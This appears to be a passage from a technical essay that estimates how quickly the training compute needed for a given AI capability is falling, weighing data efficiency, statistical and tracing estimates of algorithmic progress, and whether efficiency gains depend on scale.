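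Extra computation seemed to help more. After the 2024 round, the organisers concluded that entries using more compute tended to score higher. They now limit entries to about ten passes over the text, partly because children don't hear everything hundreds of times and partly because well-funded groups had an advantage. They didn't limit FLOP because, by some estimates, the entries are unlikely to use more computation than a child's brain does.

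### A bigger network or a better algorithm?

The brain's size could explain part of the gap, because larger networks need less data to reach the same performance. The brain has perhaps ten to twenty times as many synapses as the largest models have parameters. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study described the effect with a formula for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

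Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the researchers estimated the other constants from their experiments.

Suppose a developer divides its compute optimally between N and D, then makes N infinitely large. The A/N^α term disappears, so D can shrink until the last term has grown by the same amount. This cuts the data needed by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β), or about 8.5 with DeepMind's published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Patel rounds this to 10 and concludes that size can't explain a gap of thousands or more. That is sound for present methods, but a different algorithm could have different exponents.

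The best evidence that a different algorithm can learn from much less data comes from games. In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns to predict the results of its actions, then uses those predictions to plan or practise. EfficientZero V2 (2024) beats the human baseline on average across 26 Atari games after about two hours of play. People still do better than all such systems on nine of the games, most of which require long or systematic exploration. Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft entirely from recordings and outperformed earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data.

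Byrnes thinks current algorithms lack something more basic. A teenager can learn to drive in about thirty hours, after years of other experience. He argues that no known general-purpose algorithm could do the same after the equivalent of eighteen years of virtual worlds, videos and books, because self-driving companies would otherwise have taken that easier route. The LessWrong essay gives a 60% chance that a much larger EfficientZero, with some modest additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Even if Byrnes is right that an important algorithm is missing, his example doesn't show how much computation it would need.

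### Learning more from the same text

Large developers have their own reason to want data efficiency. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year while the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold. The paper examines how good a model could get from 200 million tokens if compute were unlimited.

Repeating the text and enlarging the model helped only up to a point, after which the model fitted its training text too closely and got worse at predicting new text. The researchers fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which keeps parameters small. The best setting for the largest models was thirty times the usual one. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters each matched a result for which the standard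 recipe would need 3.75 times as much text. The researchers estimate that this figure would rise to 5.17 with unlimited compute.

Q Labs, an AI research company, turned the same problem into an open contest with 100 million tokens of text. In March 2026, its *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency. An ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on the contest's text, had matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens. Q Labs' list of contest records gives the computing time for each entry. The costs below use the earlier price of $2 per hour for an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip.

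| Entry in 2026 | Loss on unseen text | H100-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First baseline, 26 February | 3.402 | 6 | $13 |
| Best two-hour entry, 4 May | 3.144 | 16 | $31 |
| Ensemble, 19 March | 3.045 | 700 | $1,400 |
| Ensemble, 23 April | 3.001 | 2,200 | $4,400 |

At a loss of 3.4, a model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens, compared with 20 at a loss of 3.0.

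In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) later raised the data saving to about 12.9 times. They saved hundreds of copies during a few long training runs rather than training every model from scratch. They trained most copies partly on the previous copy's predictions, then combined the results. The method needed only 56 passes over the text to match an ordinary ensemble that had used 256. But going from 256 passes to 960 raised the data saving only from about 12 times to 12.9.

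Q Labs staff calculated the tenfold figure and wrote most of the later paper, so neither is an independent check on the other. But the contest code is public, and Kim and colleagues at Stanford had already found sizeable savings with similar methods. Their ratio is smaller partly because their baseline was a recipe already tuned for training repeatedly on the same text. Some of Slowrun's progress may come from contestants tuning their methods to the text used for scoring, but Mandal and colleagues' models also improved on separate tests.

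Those tests also show how far the models are from human learning. The best ensemble correctly answered 49% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions on which guessing would score about 25%. Most twelve-year-olds would probably do much better, having heard roughly as many words as the models were trained on. A thirteenfold saving is also tiny compared with a gap of 100,000-fold or more.

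### When saving data also saves compute

For an ensemble, the earlier rule of thumb for training compute becomes:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters per model × distinct tokens × passes × number of models

The fixed-data methods reduce the number of distinct tokens by increasing the other quantities. If a method cuts the data by a factor of s but multiplies the FLOP per distinct token by r, total compute is multiplied by r/s, so the method saves compute only if r is smaller than s.

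In Slowrun, r was far larger. Q Labs says that an hour on eight H100s is 100 times the compute its standard model needs for one pass over the 100 million tokens. One pass over 1 billion tokens would therefore take about 0.8 H100-hours with a model of the same size, or 8 with a model ten times larger. The March ensemble took about 700 H100-hours. By this rough estimate, training on a tenth of the data took between 90 and 900 times as much compute.

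A large developer that has run out of good text might accept that trade. A small actor usually has no reason to, because it can't afford the compute to train on all the text that already exists. The Chinchilla study recommends twenty tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a $1 million budget of 10^24 FLOP would train a model of about 90 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens, about an eighth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1.

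Other data-saving methods often require extra computation too. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents related to those in its training set, then added them to the training text. This recovered up to about 60% of the benefit of having twenty times as much original text, but writing the documents took more computation. Systems that practise inside their own predictions also do much of their learning from imagined experience, which a count of real data leaves out. Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, a board-game system that trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could imagine the rest, he would still consider the 40 million important.

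Some improvements save both data and computation. Lee and colleagues' grid simulations worked better as preparation than ten times as many tokens of web text, so they reduced computation too. Data-efficient methods can also come to need less computation as people refine them. In early March, a Slowrun ensemble took more than ten hours to reach a loss of 3.166, and by 4 May another entry had reached 3.144 in under two hours. These gains are useful but far too small to put AGI within a small actor's budget.

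Copying a child's learning would take little compute only if the brain does little computation for each word the child hears. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain performs about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in twelve years. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took nearly 4 × 10^25 FLOP. By these figures, the child uses less than a hundred-thousandth of the model's tokens but about a hundredth of its compute. At 10^17 FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, the child and the model would use about the same amount of compute, so an algorithm that learned just as the brain does would need far less text but no less compute.

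Learning from less data could still save money where data is expensive. Patel says that the companies supplying expert examples to AI developers earn billions of dollars a year. A small actor can't pay hundreds of specialists for every skill it wants a model to have, so a system that could learn a profession from a few textbooks would remove a large expense, even if it needed as much compute as before.

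## How fast is the compute needed for a fixed capability falling?

The training compute needed to match an existing model falls each year, but estimates of how fast vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a fall of 2× to 6× a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites 3× to 60×. Over three years, the compute needed would fall eightfold at the lowest of these rates and more than 200,000-fold at the highest.

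### Tracing the cheapest model

One way to measure how fast the required compute is falling is to pick a capability level, such as a score on a test, and list the models that have reached it, with their release dates and training compute. The researcher keeps only the models that used less compute than every earlier one, then fits a straight line to the base-10 logarithm of their compute against release date. If the line falls by s a year, the compute needed shrinks by a factor of 10^s a year.

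Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, tracked the compute needed to train an image-recognition network to the level of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right answer for 79.1% of the test images. Hernandez and Brown retrained most of the later designs themselves. For each design, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images it processed in training before it matched AlexNet. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times fewer FLOP, because it made 22 times fewer passes over the images and used half as many operations on each pass. A 44-fold fall in seven years means that the compute needed halved every 16 months, or fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

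Rerunning the training gave reliable FLOP counts, but small choices still affected the result. Adjusting the learning rate often increased the measured saving two- to fourfold. AlexNet reached almost all of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured saving would have been 30×.

The choice of capability level can matter even more. Newer algorithms seem to save more compute at harder levels, because an old design can reach an easy level with a little extra compute but may need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the estimated rate can vary about tenfold for this reason.

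### Fitting a formula to many models

The alternative is to use every model with known data, not just the record-holders, and fit a formula that links capability, compute and date. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, started from the Chinchilla formula for a model's loss and added two multipliers:

L = E + A/(q_N N)^α + B/(q_D D)^β

The multipliers q_N and q_D measure how effective each parameter and each training token is compared with a reference year. The researchers assumed that both multipliers grow at constant rates, so a later model has a lower loss for the same number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D). Fitting the formula gives the growth rates, which can be used to calculate how much less compute would be needed to reach the same loss a year later.

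*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* analyzed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed capability halved every 8.4 months, which is usually rounded to 3× a year. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or about 1.8× to 6.3× a year, which matches the range in the *International AI Safety Report*. A later calculation with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64× a year.

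Loss measures only how well a model predicts text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced it with a capability score. They put 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then used a simpler formula:

C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's capability score and F is its training compute. The slope k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k at 0.168, the average across three generations of Meta's Llama models. They used Llama because Meta trained the models in each generation with the same recipe at different sizes. With k, they could calculate b for any other model from its score and compute.

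Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. For C to stay the same, log F must fall by 0.297/0.168 a year, so the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

That figure depends heavily on the slope k. With the same yearly rise in b, Llama 2's slope of 0.20 would give about 4× a year, and Llama 3.1's slope of 0.12 would give about 12×. When the researchers also recalculated the rise in b for each generation, Llama 3.1 gave 20×, and the intervals for the three generations ran from 1× to 50×. They couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 was so different.

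As a check, they also traced the models that used the least compute to reach a given capability. Across ten overlapping capability ranges, the compute needed fell by between 2× and 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. They considered this method unreliable and put it in an appendix.

### The recent estimates

Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), thinks tracing deserves more trust. He points out that the Llama slopes come from only twelve models. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. He drew a separate trend line for every five points on the index. On the median line, the compute needed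 fell by 16× a year. An average weighted by his own judgement of each line gave nearly 60×.

The 60× figure depends heavily on the line for 45 points, where the compute needed falls by about 30,000× a year. That line begins with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the compute. xAI had probably made up for weaker methods with more compute, since algorithms did not improve tenfold in a week. When Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the weighted average fell to 44×, but the median stayed at 16×.

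The line with the most models is a better guide. It starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, covers 28 months and falls by 8.6× a year. Taking other research into account, Scher expected about 20× for the following year rather than 60×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after training with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher also predicted that within a year some model would score 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentyfold reduction. A reader who had called his method unreliable guessed 3 × 10^23, a reduction of about thirteenfold. The two forecasts were much closer than the dispute over method suggested, although the reader thought that reductions measured on the index would overstate real progress. A fair check would need scores calculated the same way as in 2025.

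In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI, the lead author of both statistical papers, reviewed the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess for all training was a gain of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though he stressed that the number might change from day to day. He also estimated the gain without a large dataset, by comparing two OpenAI models. gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Using the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models, he estimated a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

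*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four earlier estimates and finds that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 2.5× a year (0.92 log points), with a range of about 1.5× to 7.5×. But half the weight goes to an estimate for running models, not training them, because Tadepalli wants to know how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run. His result is therefore weak evidence against a 10× annual fall in training compute.

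| Source | What it covers | Method | Yearly fall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | Tracing | 1.7× | 1.6× if AlexNet had stopped early |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language-model pre-training, 2012–2023 | Statistical fit | About 3× | 1.8×–6.3×, later 1.5×–64× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Language models, mostly pre-training | Statistical fit | 6× | 1×–50× |
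| Ho and colleagues (2025) | The same data | Tracing | 10× (median) | 2×–400× |
| MIRI | Language models, 2023–2025 | Tracing | 16× (median), 60× (weighted) | Scher's own view: 20×, 80% interval 2×–200× |
| Epoch AI | All language-model training | Judgement from earlier estimates | 10× | 80% interval 2×–50× |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running costs | Weighted average of four estimates | 2.5× | 1.5×–7.5× |

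The seven results in the table are not fully independent. Ho led the two statistical papers and wrote the Epoch AI review, Scher used Epoch AI's compute figures, and Tadepalli's pool includes the 2024 estimate.

Estimates can also agree by accident. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes argues that three well-known figures of roughly 3× to 4× a year describe different things. One of them, from Gundlach and colleagues' *The Price of Progress* (2025), is about using models. That paper found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5× to 10× a year, and attributed about 3× a year to better algorithms after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. This helps a small actor run a model, but is weak evidence about the cost of training one.

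### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap between 3× and 10× comes from what the researchers counted. The 2024 paper covers only pre-training, but developers now also improve models through post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to follow instructions and reason through problems. Ho's review puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Eli Lifland's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* found that most estimates at a fixed level of performance were around 2.5× to 3.5× a year, but his best guess for overall progress was 6.3×.

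Post-training compute is also hard to account for because developers rarely publish it, so Scher's figures mostly leave it out. He thinks it adds less than 10% for the vast majority of the models he studied, though not for Grok 4. Reasoning models also move some of the cost from training to the user, who pays for the long intermediate text they generate.

Alibaba's Qwen models suggest this isn't the whole explanation. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took around a tenth of the compute to train and scored higher. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by about 40× a year. The new model produced many more tokens per answer, but the two models were close in ability before post-training, when that advantage would not have applied.

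**Few models and uncertain compute.** Many of the trend lines rest on a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If compute kept falling at that rate for a year, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. That rate is clearly implausible, but milder versions of the same problem can be hard to spot.

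Tracing is also unusually sensitive to errors. If someone underestimates a model's compute, the model looks like a new record and lowers the line. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates around 200× a year because Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute for a couple of small models. He corrected these and used only estimates that Epoch AI rates as confident or likely, which excluded important models whose developers keep their compute secret. OpenAI's o1, for example, probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, so including it would have made the line for 45 points less steep.

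**Benchmarks and better data.** Developers can train models on the kinds of questions in popular benchmarks, so scores may rise faster than general ability. On one of Scher's lines, the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, is at the same level as EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, which was released a year later and has 1.2 billion. The small model probably couldn't replace the large one in most kinds of work. The index also includes tasks such as using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023, and this makes the older models look worse.

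Some of the gain is real but narrow. Ho thinks that better data, often aimed at particular tasks, may account for much of the measured progress. Such data can reduce the compute needed for those tasks far more than for others. An AGI would have to do nearly all tasks, so the average fall in compute needed for benchmarks may overstate the fall in compute needed for AGI.

A distilled model can appear to need little compute because researchers usually count only its own training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of that model's training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled. Including them gave about 5× a year, close to the main estimate of 6×, so distillation doesn't seem to explain that result. But developers often don't disclose distillation, so nobody can be sure which models are distilled.

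Scher argues that distilled models should count, since anyone catching up can use existing models. Counting them is reasonable for estimating how quickly a capability spreads, but not for estimating how much compute it would take to reach that capability without a stronger model to copy.

### Are all laboratories equally efficient?

The most serious technical objection to the 3× estimate is in Whitfill (2025), *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The formula behind that estimate treats all developers as having equally good algorithms at any given time, because its multipliers q_N and q_D depend only on the year. In reality, the quality of algorithms differs between developers such as Anthropic, xAI and a university laboratory, and it may affect how much data and compute each developer chooses to use.

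If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit will attribute some of the improvement from algorithms to the data, which makes β too high. The estimated rate of progress will then be too low, because it is the yearly improvement divided by β. If developers with better algorithms use less data because they need less to stay ahead, the estimate will be too high. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when data and algorithm quality had a correlation of 0.5, and as 93% when the correlation was −0.5.

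There is some evidence that the 2024 estimate is too high. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. The rate is calculated by dividing by β, so a β nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. Because the rate is an exponent, correcting it would turn a yearly fall of 3× into one of 3^(1/9), or about 1.13×.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument. The two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 paper attributes the gap to the sizes of the models in its data. Ho nevertheless accepts that the objection could be devastating for his estimate.

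A rate as low as 1.13× a year is hard to reconcile with the comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. They came out about five years apart, and five years of progress at that rate would equal less than a doubling of compute. Doubling GPT-3's training compute would not have produced a model nearly as good as gpt-oss-20b. The 2025 paper also avoids part of the problem by measuring the effect of compute among models with the same recipe, though it has only three families of such models.

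The most reasonable central estimate is that the compute needed to match recent language models on benchmarks falls about 10× a year. This agrees with the longest well-populated line in Scher's data and with the median of the lines traced by Ho, Denain and colleagues. The evidence is too weak to rule out 3× or 20×. Sustained progress at 60× looks much less likely, because that figure comes from a few short, steep lines.

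### How long until a small budget is enough?

For Grok 4's capability to take 3 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 5 × 10^26, the compute needed must fall by a factor of about 1,700. The smaller run would cost about $300,000 at the price used earlier. The earlier formula for a steady yearly fall, log F / log g, gives these waits:

| Yearly fall | Years needed | Date, counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025 |
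|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10.7 | Early 2036 |
| 3× | 6.8 | Spring 2032 |
| 10× | 3.2 | Autumn 2028 |
| 20× | 2.5 | Around the start of 2028 |
| 60× | 1.8 | Spring 2027 |

The time required also depends on the starting model. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the compute, so Grok 4 was probably an inefficient way to reach that level. If we start from GPT-5 instead, the compute needed still has to fall by a factor of about 330, which takes 5.3 years at 3× a year and 2.5 years at 10×.

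Cheaper chips would shorten the wait for a fixed budget. Tadepalli cites an estimate that hardware delivers about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year. If algorithmic efficiency also improved 3× a year, the price of training Grok 4 would fall from about $500 million to $300,000 in around 5.5 years, compared with 6.8 years from algorithmic gains alone. With a 10× annual algorithmic gain, it would take 2.9 years instead of 3.2.

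These dates are for Grok 4's capability, which is not AGI by the definition used here. The same calculation can't be done for AGI until somebody has built one, because it starts from the amount of compute that took. The calculation also assumes that the rate holds for longer than the period most of the recent data cover. Scher's longest lines span less than two and a half years.

The calculation also assumes that better algorithms save the same factor of compute at every scale. That may be badly wrong. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for less than 100× of an estimated 22,000× gain when they looked at small amounts of training compute.

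## Do efficiency gains help small training runs as much as large ones?

A training method that halves the compute needed at every scale helps a run of 10^21 FLOP as much as one of 10^26. On a graph of capability against compute, it shifts the whole curve sideways. If the gain grows with scale, the curve gets steeper, and the saving might be negligible for a small run and a thousandfold for a large one.

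A language model's loss tends to fall as a power of its training compute C:

L = E + A/C^α

A method that lowers A without changing α shifts the curve, while one that raises α makes it steeper. If the old method has exponent α₁ and the new one α₂, the new method reduces the compute needed by a factor proportional to C^(α₂/α₁ − 1), where C is the compute it uses. When the exponents are equal, this factor is the same at every scale.

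### Undoing a decade of improvements

Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models with older methods to find out which kind of gain accounts for past progress. They started with a 3.6-million-parameter transformer. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the network design behind nearly all current language models, and it lets each token draw directly on the tokens before it. They replaced the model's modern components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

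Most of the components saved little compute. The current method of keeping the network's internal values in a stable range cut compute by a factor of 1.87 compared with the original method. Adam, the usual method of adjusting parameters, cut it by the same factor compared with a simpler predecessor. A newer way of encoding word order cut it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. Changes to the learning-rate schedule saved less than 5%.

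These savings didn't multiply either. If they had, reverting four components together would have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.43, but it fell by a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the older components work better with each other than with modern ones. Combining the savings reported separately for each invention therefore exaggerates the total.

By contrast, the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the leading design for language before the transformer, grew with compute. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a limited memory of what came before. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, so its advantage grew about fourfold as compute increased thirtyfold.

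The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. By the formula above, the transformer's advantage grows as about C^0.39, or roughly 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. A transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, so the later refinements helped almost equally at every scale tested.

Gundlach and colleagues found one other large scale-dependent gain, which came from correcting a mistake in how developers divided compute between a transformer's size and its training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published guidance implying that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. The 2022 Chinchilla study found that both should grow about equally. The two recipes perform almost identically between about 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, so an error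 in the first would have been hard to notice at that scale. By 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the correction reduces the compute needed more than ninefold.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total efficiency gain of 21,400× over an LSTM by extrapolating to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which they took as the 2025 compute frontier. The switch to the transformer accounted for 846× and the Chinchilla correction for nearly 10×, together 91% of the total when counted in orders of magnitude. For the period up to 2023, they could explain 6,930× of the 22,000× gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. A later revision of the paper lowers the 6,930× to about 3,360×.

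On this account, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of inventions came from growing use of two old ones. If a developer had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of its training runs, its algorithms would still seem to improve every year when measured against an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger modern transformers would appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but nothing relative to earlier transformers of the same general design.

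According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), efficiency gains depend heavily on training runs growing. If runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP from 2017 to 2025, the same inventions would have improved efficiency by 155× instead of 21,400×. Nearly all of the 155× would still have come from the transformer.

### Five orders of magnitude of extrapolation

The figure for 10^23 FLOP is extrapolated from much smaller experiments. The largest LSTM runs in the study used less than 10^17 FLOP, and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calls the extrapolation heroic. The advantage of one design over another could change at larger scales. He still thinks the results meaningfully strengthen the case that efficiency gains depend on scale, partly because researchers already had evidence that some designs scale better than others.

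The estimated total gain is sensitive to small errors in slope. In their revision, Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and the total for 2023 ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain each time, so that finding is more robust than any of the totals.

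The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. The same paper contains a precedent. Adam's predecessor had long seemed far worse than Adam for training transformers, until other researchers found that using small batches of data closed much of the gap.

One of the supposedly constant gains may grow with scale. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token, and Gundlach and colleagues credited this design with a fixed 2× gain. Forethought cites two later papers, one that puts the gain at 7× for 10^22 FLOP and another that puts it at 20× for 10^20. In both papers, the gain increases with compute.

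A commenter on Byrnes's analysis of the same question doubted that Ho and colleagues' statistical method can reliably separate the effect of newer algorithms from the effect of larger runs. The dataset contains models of many dates and sizes, which should in principle make the separation possible, but the newer models were usually also the larger ones.

### Gains that appear only in large runs

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts well-known improvements by whether their benefits depend on using a lot of compute, and takes the size of each gain from published results. It classes the transformer (20× to 50×), mixture-of-experts (7× to 11×) and sparse attention (about 5× to 7×), in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, as compute-dependent. The gains it classes as compute-independent were under 2×.

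The researchers then trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each and measured how much compute each improvement saved. The improvements included layer normalisation, which keeps a network's internal values stable, rotary embeddings, which encode word order, and multi-query attention, which reduces the memory needed to run a model.

| Improvement | Their classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
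|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, with a faster attention program | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

A figure below 1× means the change made training less efficient. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the results support their framework, since the compute-dependent methods improved as the model grew. But neither method was yet useful at 110 million parameters, and the gains that were supposed to be constant had shrunk. The combined gain roughly halved when the model size doubled. If that pattern is real, these methods help small runs most, although two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

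In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), a co-author of the project, drew the bolder conclusion that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A critic replied in an online discussion that this was false, because the original papers on the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention used final runs of around 10^19 FLOP. A run of that size would cost $10 at the price used earlier. Sanderson and colleagues' own figures for the first transformers, 3.3 × 10^18 and 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, support the critic.

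The critic also objected that the only compute-dependent method tested at that point was multi-query attention, which is meant to make models cheaper to run, so a test of training loss could hardly show its value. The results now include sparse attention, but the experiments still don't cover the two largest gains on the list, mixture-of-experts and the transformer's advantage over older designs.

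As the exchange illustrates, a gain can be detectable in a $10 experiment and still be worth far more to someone who can spend $100 million. Josephson answered a similar objection by saying that the "small" experiments of leading companies use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal effects that an independent researcher would miss. That may well be true of today's unpublished methods, but the best-known cases don't show it.

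### The case for better data

Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the gain credited to algorithms came from better training data, so scale dependence may not be the main explanation for recent progress. Developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered text, and increasingly with synthetic text that other models generate for the tasks developers care about. Millidge sees signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, through new attention designs, an optimizer called Muon and reinforcement learning. He thinks even reinforcement learning depended partly on data, because a model has to succeed at a task sometimes before it can learn from rewards.

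An experiment on Dwarkesh Patel's website, *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), tests part of this argument. It took one open training recipe and one public text dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for better recipes.

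If the two savings were independent, they would combine to about 44×. The measured joint improvement was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. The authors call the gains mostly independent because a simple sum of the two effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, but the compute savings from the recipes and the data seem to overlap considerably.

Patel's experiment also suggests that better data helps small runs more. A small model has little capacity to spare, so training on useless text hurts its performance. A large one can absorb plenty of mediocre text, and strict filtering can leave it with so little data that it must train on the same pages dozens of times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper Forethought cites, claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, the gain from filtering shrinks as runs get larger, whereas the transformer's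 gain grows.

Better training data only slightly improves loss on standard texts, the measure behind Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, but it improves scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning much more. Data is therefore a poor explanation for the 22,000× gain that Gundlach and colleagues set out to account for, but a good one for the faster rates that researchers have found with benchmarks. Better data also fits Ho's observation that capabilities improved over the year before his 2026 review although training compute grew little.

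### Byrnes's accounting

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, excluding the transformer itself and its correct tuning, have probably raised efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. His estimate includes 2–3× from mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5× from five improvements that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and a guess of 2× from tricks they left out.

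He divides the remaining progress into four categories. The first is methods that let models handle long texts, which are important, but he doesn't know how to quantify them. The second is programming improvements. Programmers keep finding ways to get more work out of each chip, but these gains are limited because a chip can't be more than fully used. The third is better data. The fourth is changes that give a model new abilities, such as reasoning training, which he thinks are hard to express as savings.

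As a rough check, he splits the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from better use of chips and 8× from data. He chose these factors so that they would multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible.

Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and he raised his estimate from 3–5× to 10× after readers objected. One reader listed more than a dozen methods used by DeepSeek and by Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, and estimated that Muon alone gives a 2× gain. One of Gundlach's co-authors replied that their paper covers only 2012 to 2023 and that several of the later methods matter. Another reader argued that reasoning training should count as an efficiency gain because it lets a small model match a much larger one that lacks it. Counting it that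 way is more useful for a small actor, so Byrnes's 10× is best read as a limit on one source of savings.

Byrnes's low figure also conflicts with that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that algorithmic improvements were worth about 4× a year. Over seven years, that rate would compound to about 16,000×. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure includes work to keep ever larger clusters of chips running efficiently, which outsiders already count as growth in compute. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this because its methods are secret.

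### Training with 10^21 to 10^23 FLOP

Runs of this size cost about $1,000 to $100,000 at the earlier price, and they are well above the scale at which the transformer pays off. The fitted curves and the Chinchilla calculation of Gundlach and colleagues give these rough savings:

| Training compute | Tuned modern transformer over LSTM | Part due to the Chinchilla correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP | 200× | 1.0× |
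| 10^21 FLOP | 1,300× | 1.8× |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3,000× | 3.4× |
| 10^23 FLOP | 8,000× | 7.3× |

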